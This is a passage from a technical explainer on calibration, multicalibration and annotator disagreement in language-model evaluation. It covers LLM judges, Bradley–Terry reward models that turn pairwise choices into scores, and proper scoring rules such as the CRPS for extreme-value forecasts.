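If no gradual adjustment can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The proof takes a function h that reveals a calibration error of size β and adds β × h(f) to every output f. Expanding the square shows that the Brier score changes by −2β² plus at most β², so it falls by at least β². The model that outputs 0.8 for everything has a β of 0.1, and reducing its confidence to 0.7 lowers the score by exactly 0.01. A similar theorem holds for log loss if the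 adjustments act on the log-odds.

The guarantee applies only to models whose outputs leave little room for improvement. Błasiok and colleagues argue informally that large neural networks should qualify, because a few extra layers could make any gradual adjustment to the outputs, and training would already have found one that helped. The room for improvement must also be small on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but were poorly calibrated on test images.

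Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and tested it in more than 650 experiments. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many models trained further as assistants were overconfident, which fits the theory, since training on human preferences or rewards usually doesn't minimise a proper loss. Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics, where their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

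None of this ensures that confidence is calibrated on each type of question. In the quiz where every answer gets 0.7, the post-processing gap is zero because any adjustment treats easy and hard questions alike. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that for a model to be well calibrated on a particular benchmark, the condition on the loss has to hold on that benchmark separately. They assume it does when the benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of the training data. Correcting the model's confidence on a small slice of the data would barely lower the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to do so.

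### Calibration within every group

Multicalibration is a stronger condition that requires calibration inside each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the error as the largest value, over all groups c and tests w, of

|E[c(x) w(f(x)) (y − f(x))]|

The function c(x) is 1 for questions in the group and 0 for the rest, while w selects levels of confidence (or, for a reward model, the highest scores). If the only group is "all questions", the formula reduces to ECE or smooth calibration error, depending on which tests the evaluator allows. If the easy half of the quiz is also a group, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the model fails. If every question is its own group, only the true probabilities pass, and the grouping loss is zero.

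The definition allows larger errors in small groups, because it multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the cases. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a version with the same property, which allows each group a mean squared calibration error of α divided by the group's share. If α is 0.001, a group with half of the cases can be off by about 4 percentage points, and a group with 1% of the cases by about 32. An evaluator who cares about a small group should therefore check the error within that group, whatever the multicalibration score is.

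### Calibration by language

Evaluators can easily check calibration by language, since they usually know which language a question is in. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. For Meta's Llama 3, the ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. A mostly English test set would hide this gap. If nine questions in ten were in English, the ECE of the whole set could not exceed 6.5%.

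The calibration gap between English and other languages varied by model. Alibaba's Qwen3, whose training data covers 119 languages, had an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% elsewhere. Olmo 3 was slightly worse in English, at 28.7% against 27.2%. Llama 3's ECE ranged from 8% in Yoruba to 42% in Chinese. However, Llama 3 got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, when guessing would have got 25%. Low confidence in such answers is good calibration, but it doesn't help users tell which answers are right.

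The gap also appeared when Llama 3 wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list. Zhou and colleagues measured its confidence on a set of open questions in four ways, and the average ECE was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in other languages.

The usual repairs map each stated confidence to a corrected one. Temperature scaling divides the model's log-odds scores by a single constant, which makes all its answers more or less confident. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never slopes downwards. Zhou and colleagues fitted a single correction across all languages for Llama 3 and for Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere.

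| ECE across languages | Llama 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 22.4% | 24.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 20.2% | 9.2% |

Aya was overconfident in every language, so a single correction could improve all of them. Llama 3 was well calibrated in English, but its errors varied across other languages, and a single correction barely helped. Llama 3's ECE fell to 3.1% when the researchers chose a separate correction for each language and also read the model's confidence from earlier layers.

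### Correcting topics and styles of reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues corrected a model's confidence for many overlapping groups at once. They had Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons step by step, answer questions from four benchmarks. In a separate request, they asked it whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as its initial confidence.

Their procedure takes each combination of a group and a confidence level and multiplies its share of the cases by the squared gap between its confidence and accuracy. It then resets the confidence in the combination with the largest product to the observed accuracy, and repeats. Each step lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by exactly that product.

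The researchers made some of the groups by clustering similar questions into topics. They based others on the written reasoning, using a second model to answer ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of it, such as whether it treated several answers as plausible.

Grouping answers by their reasoning revealed errors that cancelled out within topics. After a correction by topic alone, the computer-security answers with 70% to 80% confidence looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 90.6% for the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups. These numbers are close to those in the invented quiz. They come from only 87 answers, so the true accuracy behind the 50.0% could easily be 35% or 65%, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely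 to be due to chance.

The results for two of the benchmarks show how much calibration error can remain after an overall correction. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and PopQA contains short factual questions. The worst-topic error is the largest mean squared calibration error of any topic.

| Correction | Brier score, MMLU | Brier score, PopQA | Worst-topic error, MMLU | Worst-topic error, PopQA |
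|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.748 |
| One for all questions | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.061 | 0.436 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.192 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.030 | 0.096 |

On PopQA, a single correction for all questions cut the Brier score by more than half, but confidence in the worst topic was still off by about 66 percentage points (the square root of 0.436). Correcting by topic reduced that error to about 30 points, part of which is noise because the smallest topics had only about 40 test questions. Across the four benchmarks, correcting by reasoning group as well as topic lowered the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0%.

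Adding groups can also make the results worse. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three questions whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6. With one group that contains the first two questions, the procedure gets both exactly right. If they add a second group that contains all three questions, the most valuable first step merges questions with different true probabilities, and the procedure stops with a confidence of 0.8 for all three.

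The corrections also depend on the questions used to fit them. A topic correction fitted on MMLU made the Brier score on PopQA worse, raising it from 0.382 with no correction to 0.468. The combined correction by topic and reasoning transferred better, scoring 0.259, still far above the 0.109 of a correction fitted on PopQA itself.

### Looking for groups that have no label

Topics and languages are groups that somebody thought to check. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for miscalibrated types of question without any labels. They define the miscalibration field as

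δ(x) = η(x) − f(x)

the true probability that the answer to question x is correct, minus the stated confidence. In the quiz the field is +0.2 on the easy half and −0.2 on the hard half. Negative values mean overconfidence.

Nobody can observe the field at a single question, because an answer is simply right or wrong. At a confidence of 0.7, the residual y − f is either 0.3 or −0.7. The method has to average the residuals of similar questions, and the hard part is deciding which questions are similar. It works as follows:

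1. Record the language model's internal state after it has read the question.
2. Use a small neural network to turn that state into a point in a new space.
3. Estimate the field at each point as a weighted average of the residuals of training questions, with weights that shrink quickly with distance.
4. Train the small network to make the average squared estimate as large as possible.

If overconfident and underconfident questions lie close together, their residuals cancel and the estimates are near zero, so the fourth step pushes them apart. But this step could also move every question far from all the others, which would make each estimate useless because it would just be that question's own residual. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar penalise the network when the total weight of a question's neighbours falls below 20. They choose the remaining settings by checking whether adding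 the estimated field to the stated confidence lowers the Brier score on separate validation questions.

They first tried the method on 10,000 artificial cases whose true field they knew. The cases formed three clusters. In one, the stated confidence was correct, and in the other two the true log-odds were one unit higher or lower than stated, so a stated 50% should have been 73% or 27%. The overall calibration looked nearly perfect. On held-out cases, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. A high correlation means that the method found the pattern of the errors, but it could still have got their size wrong. In a second test, where the field rose and fell in waves, the estimates were least reliable when the waves were both weak and closely spaced.

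The main study tested twelve models on each of four datasets, for 48 combinations. Three of the datasets were multiple-choice exams, where the forecast is the model's confidence in its chosen answer. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses labeled with the one a person preferred, so the forecast is a predicted preference. For each combination, the researchers formed an overconfident slice (estimated field below −0.05) and an underconfident slice (above 0.05), and measured the smECE of each on held-out data.

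In 18 of the 48 pairs, the worse slice had an smECE at least 0.06 above that of the whole test set. One of the largest gaps, about 0.13, was for Qwen3-8B on the preference data, and the dataset's own division into helpfulness and harmlessness questions did not reveal it. In many other pairs, the gap was close to zero.

The paper reports that the worst slice in each of those 18 pairs held 41% of the test examples on average. Its list of individual slice sizes gives a lower average, about 26%, with a range from 0.7% to 48%. By either average, most of these slices are too large to dismiss as rare cases.

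Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration over all questions but did not reliably fix the slices, and they often made calibration worse where it had been good. Both methods give questions with the same confidence the same correction, so they can't fix questions that need opposite corrections. A correction based on the estimated field reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident slices and did not worsen calibration elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours this method because the same field defined the slices and supplied the corrections.

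All twelve models were base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because further training often damages calibration and pushes confidence towards the extremes. Their counts don't measure how common hidden miscalibration is in the assistants people use, although the computer-security example came from a model that had received such training.

### How many answers a slice needs

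Checking calibration by slice takes a lot of data, because each slice has to be divided again into confidence bins. Suppose a model is right on exactly 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The table shows the error an evaluator would still measure, on average, in a single bin.

| Answers in the bin | Average apparent error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 8 percentage points |
| 100 | 4 percentage points |
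| 1,000 | 1 percentage point |

Measuring the accuracy in that bin to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 answers. Fedorova and colleagues found 39 topics in MMLU. With ten confidence bins per topic, they would need about 125,000 answers if the topics did not overlap, and their test set had 4,126. They left subgroups with fewer than 20 answers out of their plots of errors by topic and style of reasoning, but chance alone can still produce errors of 8 points in a subgroup of 20.

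Futami and Ishida's result is more encouraging. With a finite number of groups and confidence bins, the uncertainty in the multicalibration error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of group-bin combinations. Going from 10 combinations to 1,000 makes the uncertainty about 1.6 times as large. But this result applies to errors weighted by each group's share of the cases. To find the error inside a group with 1% of the cases, an evaluator has to divide by 0.01, which makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker.

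Searching for the worst slice can make calibration error look larger than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 100 slices of 100 answers each, all at 70% confidence, the worst slice will appear to be off by about 13 points by chance. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the slice on one part of the data and measuring its error on another, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did.

They also ran their search on shuffled data for six of the 48 pairs. They randomly reassigned the training and validation labels, which breaks the link between a question and whether the answer was right, and repeated the procedure 20 times. The average gap between the worst slice and the whole test set was zero for three pairs, and 0.025, 0.040 and 0.063 for the other three. Some of the gap in those three may be real, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the model's stated confidence, so the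 search can still separate high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones.

The gap was larger with the true labels than with shuffled labels in all six pairs. For Qwen3-8B on the preference data, it was 0.135 with the true labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence of hidden miscalibration in these six pairs, which the researchers had picked because their fields varied a lot. It is weaker evidence for the count of 18, because seven of those gaps were between 0.06 and 0.07, about as large as the biggest gap from shuffled labels. The smallest of the 18 slices contained about eight questions, from a test set of roughly 1,200 used with a one-billion-parameter model.

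## Predicted preferences when annotators disagree

A calibration test requires marking each answer right or wrong. But people often disagree about which of two summaries is better, and there may be no right answer. To evaluate a language model that makes these judgments (an "LLM judge"), researchers usually take the majority or median of the human labels and report one number for how well the model agrees with it. A judge that errs on items everyone agrees about can get the same score as one that errs only on disputed items.

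### Agreement coefficients

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is high whenever one label is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. If two people each mark 10% of comments as toxic, random labels would differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. If they actually differ on 10% of comments, their raw agreement is 90% but their alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. On a rating scale, alpha can count a gap between 1 and 5 as larger than one between 1 and 2. Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for chance agreement between two raters.

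How far a model seems to fall short of human agreement can depend on the measure used. *Rating Roulette* (2025) examines MT-Bench, a dataset in which people compare chatbot answers. Human judges agreed with each other 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of 0.478. Qwen 3 agreed with the humans 71.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.426. The model trails by 11 percentage points on raw agreement but by only 0.05 on alpha.

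Many researchers take it as a sign that a model is good enough when its agreement with humans is close to the agreement between humans. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), kappa was 0.52 between an LLM judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts. The paper suggests that much of the difficulty therefore comes from the task rather than the judge. That may be true, but similar kappas don't show that the judge and the second expert had trouble with the same items.

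### Splitting the items by how much people agree

*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined the results behind such averages. One of its datasets was MNLI, in which five people read each pair of sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers drew 20 labels per pair from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the most common one with the human majority label.

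| Annotators who chose the majority label | Share of pairs | Alpha between humans | Alpha, human majority and model | Raw agreement, human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| Five of five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The model got 11% of the unanimous pairs wrong, but an apparent lead on the disputed pairs made up for this in the average, so overall it seems to match the humans. On SNLI, a similar dataset, the model disagreed with 20% of the unanimous labels. The pattern also held for SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5. For coherence, alpha was 0.55 between the experts and 0.49 between their median and Mistral Large. On the 12% of summaries where the experts were unanimous, alpha between Mistral Large and the experts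 was only 0.35.

Sorting the examples by annotator agreement largely determines the values in the human column. Five annotators form ten pairs, and when they split four to one, four of those pairs disagree, regardless of which sentences they labeled. With three equally common labels, chance disagreement is two thirds, so alpha must be 1 − 0.4/0.667 = 0.40, almost exactly the reported 0.39. For unanimous examples, alpha is 1.00 by definition.

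On disputed items, a random labeller can seem to agree with humans more than they agree with each other. If five people split three to two on a yes-or-no question, two of them picked at random agree 40% of the time, while a coin toss matches the majority 50% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues simulated this with two artificial annotators and a random labeller. When the two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no item, any third label must match one of them. If yes and no are equally common and the annotators agree on a share c of all items, their alpha is 2c − 1, while the random labeller's alpha with either of them is 0. The random labeller therefore looks better whenever the annotators agree on less than half the items.

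### A held-out human as the baseline

The comparison is also uneven because the model is scored against a majority, in which individual errors partly cancel, while each human is scored against other individuals. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, score each human against a group too. They hold out one rater at a time, measure that person's agreement with the median of the others, and compare the result with the model's agreement.

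One reanalysis covered three software datasets with three to nine ratings per item. In one dataset, six people rated 400 commit messages (programmers' descriptions of their changes), partly on how well each message explained the reason for the change. On the half of the messages where raters disagreed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating, measured by alpha, was 0.63, compared with 0.40 between individual raters. A held-out rater scored 0.57, which was not statistically significantly different from GPT-4's score.

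Even with a fairer target, choosing items because the humans disagreed about them still affects the result. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out baseline by 0.43. To test whether selection could explain this, He and colleagues gave one human the judge's role and used only the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human judge led by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. A lead like this is therefore not evidence that a model judges hard cases better than people do.

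The same correction weakens the result for unanimous items but does not overturn it. When the held-out rater had no part in deciding which commit messages counted as unanimous, human alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for describing the change and to 0.76 for explaining the reason. GPT-4's alpha was still significantly lower on both. Across all items, the best judge from each original study trailed the held-out human in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each agreed with the median more closely than the older judge in at most four of the nine comparisons.

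In another recent study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other. The three researchers did yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science papers themselves and gave 13 models the same instructions. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the coders' alpha was 0.28, and the models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

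Nakamura and colleagues also split the texts by whether two coders agreed, then scored the models against the third coder. In the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched the third coder on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the disputed ones, where chance is 50%. The models disagreed with each other more on the texts that people disagreed about.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Nakamura and colleagues used yes-or-no categories with written definitions, while He and colleagues used ratings of quality. The political science coders also had no training or practice round. The paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably have agreed more, so these coders are an easier standard to match.

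He and colleagues propose ranking judges by a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement. A scorer that draws ratings at random in their overall proportions gets 0, and a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to each other gets 1. Each item is weighted by how much closer the human ratings are to each other than to the random scorer's. If all five ratings are equally common overall, an item rated 5, 5, 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4, 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3, 5 has no weight. This weighting prevents disputed items from inflating a judge's score, but it also means the score can't show whether a judge reproduces the disagreement.

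### Binned Jensen-Shannon divergence

Elangovan and colleagues designed a measure for that purpose. Ideally, an evaluator would compare the human and model distributions for each item, but three labels are too few to estimate a distribution. They therefore group items by their median human rating (or by the most common label, if the labels have no order), pool the labels within each group, and compare the pools:

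JS_b = Σ_r (n_r/n) × JS(human labels in bin r, model labels in bin r)

Here n_r is the number of items with median r, and n is the total. The paper works through three items on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Item | Human ratings | Bin | Model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| B | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| C | 2, 3, 3 | 3 | 2, 2 |

In bin 2, the human shares of ratings 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and the model's are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The divergence is 0.14 bits in bin 2 and 0.46 bits in bin 3. Bin 2 has two items and bin 3 has one, so the weighted average is 0.25 bits. The paper reports 0.39 for this example because its code takes the square root of each divergence and uses natural logarithms, although its formula does neither.

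The binned measure gives credit for ratings that some people chose. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 2 and 3. A judge that gives a 3 matches one of them and a judge that gives a 1 matches none, though both ratings are one step from the median. In a small example built from such items, alpha was −0.06 for both kinds of judge. On the binned measure, where lower is better, the judge that chose ratings people had given scored 0.56 and the other scored 0.65.

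The divergence can also miss errors completely, because labels from different items share a bin. If people rate one summary 2, 3, 3 and another 3, 3, 4, and a model swaps the two sets of ratings, the human and model pools are identical and the divergence is zero. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and recommend also reporting agreement on unanimous items and plotting the pools. The plot for coherence showed that Mistral Large never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of summaries.

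### The Bradley–Terry model and two groups

A reward model faces the same disagreement in its training data. The Bradley–Terry model, which the first section used to turn a gap of 1.4 into an 80% preference, gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / [e^r(A) + e^r(B)] = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Training finds the scores that minimise log loss on the recorded choices. If 65% of people choose A over B, the best gap between the two scores is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The gap reflects how many people chose A, and it would be the same if the other 35% cared ten times as much. The gaps also have to add up. If A leads B by 0.62 and B leads C by 0.62, then A leads C by 1.24, and the model must predict that 78% of people prefer A to C, even if the real share is different.

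Suppose 90% of annotators belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.7, and the other 10% to a group that prefers A with probability 0.2. A wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65% of comparisons. A model that outputs 0.65 for everyone is perfectly calibrated overall.

| | Share of annotators | Prefer A | Best reward gap | Excess log loss from predicting 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90% | 70% | +0.85 | 0.006 |
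| Smaller group | 10% | 20% | −1.39 | 0.426 |
| Everyone | 100% | 65% | +0.62 | 0.048 |

The model's log loss is 0.647 nats, against 0.600 for a model that is given each annotator's group. The difference is only 0.048 nats, but the pooled model ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the smaller group. If a developer uses the reward to decide which answer to show, everyone gets A, although four in five members of the smaller group would have preferred B. As in the city survey, an evaluator without group labels would find nothing to improve.

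### What pooled comparisons can't reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model never receives. It can be the annotator's group, the instructions the annotator followed, or anything else the training data leaves out.

They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model free to give each answer any score. Leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, the loss is minimised when each answer's predicted win probabilities against all its rivals have the same total as the observed ones. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted total, so answers with higher average win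 rates must have higher scores.

The Borda count can rank responses differently than average benefit does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes, find the information a nuisance and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the information loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give responses that include it lower scores.

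No algorithm could fix this using the comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 2 units, the average benefit would be −0.4, yet the votes would still split 80/20. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will, in some cases, rank answers differently from their average benefit. They also prove that the two rankings agree when hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. Random lapses of attention might satisfy that condition, but lasting differences between groups usually won't.

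Giving less weight to strong preferences can stop a few people with extreme views from deciding what everybody sees, which could happen under a rule that maximised average benefit. Another weakness of the Borda count, well known from voting theory, is that people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, so annotators may have a reason to do so.

### Predicting a distribution of rewards

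Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One pair of answers can't show whether a 65% preference comes from a small difference in means or from wide disagreement, since only the ratio matters. The model has to learn the difference from patterns across many comparisons.

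They tested the method on the HH-RLHF preference data, where annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't indicate which instruction applied. They measured r², the share of variation in scores that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The drop indicates that the method detected the conflict without labels for it.

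The predicted spread also helped reduce errors on prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers. On these prompts, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Another version of the new method, which predicts probabilities for a set of possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time when answers were compared by their average score. Using the first percentile of the predicted scores instead, which penalises answers with a wide spread, lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

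In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement between annotators who had the same instructions, whereas HH-RLHF mixes two sets. They used individual labels from two preference datasets, MultiPref, with four annotators per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. In a sample of the pairs they disagreed on, differences over length contributed to about 40% of disagreements and unclear requests to about 20%. Outright errors in the answers contributed to 14% in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

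They then tested whether reward models could identify divisive pairs, on which annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
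|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' training | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' training | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

For the Bradley–Terry models, the test treated a small gap in reward as a sign of disagreement. This method did slightly worse than guessing, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label. Zhang and colleagues' model matched their accuracy and identified divisive pairs better than chance, though its AUROC of about 0.6 is modest. It was also trained on more of the human data, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have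 seen almost no difference between it and a standard reward model. A wide predicted spread doesn't show who holds which view, so it could flag the two-group example above but couldn't recover the smaller group's order.

LLM judges had the same problem of picking a winner even when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested declared a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of the pairs on which they strongly disagreed.

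### Whose opinions reward models reward

Researchers can use group labels to measure which people a reward model resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from US public opinion surveys, with answers from 60 overlapping demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. For each question, Elle then took the 1-Wasserstein distance between the model's and the group's answer distributions and divided it by the largest possible distance. The model's alignment with a group is 1 minus the average of these values over all questions, so a perfect match scores 1.

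The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On a second dataset, where alignment was measured with Jensen-Shannon distance because the answers are unordered, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the models. But the models ranked the groups in similar orders. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 over all groups, with 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked relatively high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

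These rankings may partly reflect how flat the models' scores are. If a reward model gives all answers nearly the same score, its probabilities are nearly uniform, and it will be closest to the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. In the city survey, a model that scored all five answers equally would have an alignment of 0.90 with group A and 0.72 with group B, although its scores contain no information. Several such models would also rank the groups in the same order. Comparing each model with a uniform baseline would help separate this effect from a real resemblance between the model and a group. Ranks also don't show how large the differences between groups are. These models learned to compare chatbot answers, so their scores for survey options may not predict which groups they favour in ordinary use.

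### When a reward model should follow a standard

A developer may not want a reward model to reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators. If a medical chatbot must never recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug, it doesn't matter that some annotators liked an answer that did. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that judgments about refusals or toxic language depend on the application and its policies, which ties a reward model to the organisation that built it. Some developers make their standard explicit by scoring answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Wu and Bodhwani, who favour representing disagreement, accept that a single combined target can be useful when a system must eventually choose one action.

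Some disagreement also comes from unclear instructions, and there is little reason to reproduce it. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two of the smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

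Judging by popularity can penalise a model for following a policy. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever anyone might consider a request unsafe would lose all 21. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people largely agree. That would remove the unfair penalty, but the benchmark would no longer test whether the chatbot follows its policy in disputed cases.

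If the goal is to apply a standard, distance from the human distribution no longer measures error, whether the distance is total variation, Kullback-Leibler, Wasserstein or Jensen-Shannon (binned or not). Variance ratios and differences in eta-squared also become irrelevant, because a consistent judge should give the same verdict whichever group's opinion it is compared with. Disagreement among the public no longer sets a floor for the loss. Accuracy and calibration still matter, with accuracy measured against labels from people who know the standard. Both still need checking by slice, since a model might apply the same rule less accurately to answers in Hindi than to answers in English.

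This defence works only for a standard that somebody chose. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons also applies a standard, but that standard depends on who happened to annotate and on the Borda count. In the Pell Grant example, nobody decided that low-income students should hear less about financial aid. Written standards also leave some room for disagreement, as the alpha of 0.64 after the rewrite suggests. For cases that remain arguable, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 30 of 100 texts clearly meet a definition and another 20 are arguable, the share that meets it is between 30% and 50%.

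## Forecasts of extreme events: why no average score certifies a tail

Most of the forecasts discussed so far concerned a short list of possible answers. Rainfall, temperature and reward model scores can take any value on a scale, and the largest values often matter most. Statisticians have proved that no average score can confirm that a forecast has the right tail, meaning the right probabilities for ever larger values. They have also developed separate checks for tails.

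### The continuous ranked probability score

A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall is a whole distribution. Write F(z) for the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less. The standard score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here y is the outcome, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared gap is the Brier score for the event y ≤ z, so the CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds. It is a proper scoring rule and has the same units as the outcome. If G is the true distribution, the expected score of F exceeds the best possible by ∫ [F(z) − G(z)]² dz.

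An evaluator can emphasise extremes with a threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the forecast's error only at thresholds above some high value. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a normally distributed temperature forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C.

| Actual temperature | CRPS | CRPS above 40 °C only |
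|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 38 °C | 2.44 | 0.60 |

On the cooler day the weighted score is still 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% chance of a record that didn't happen. The score would be the same for any temperature up to 40 °C, so evaluators still need the ordinary CRPS to assess the rest of the distribution.

### Scoring only the extreme days

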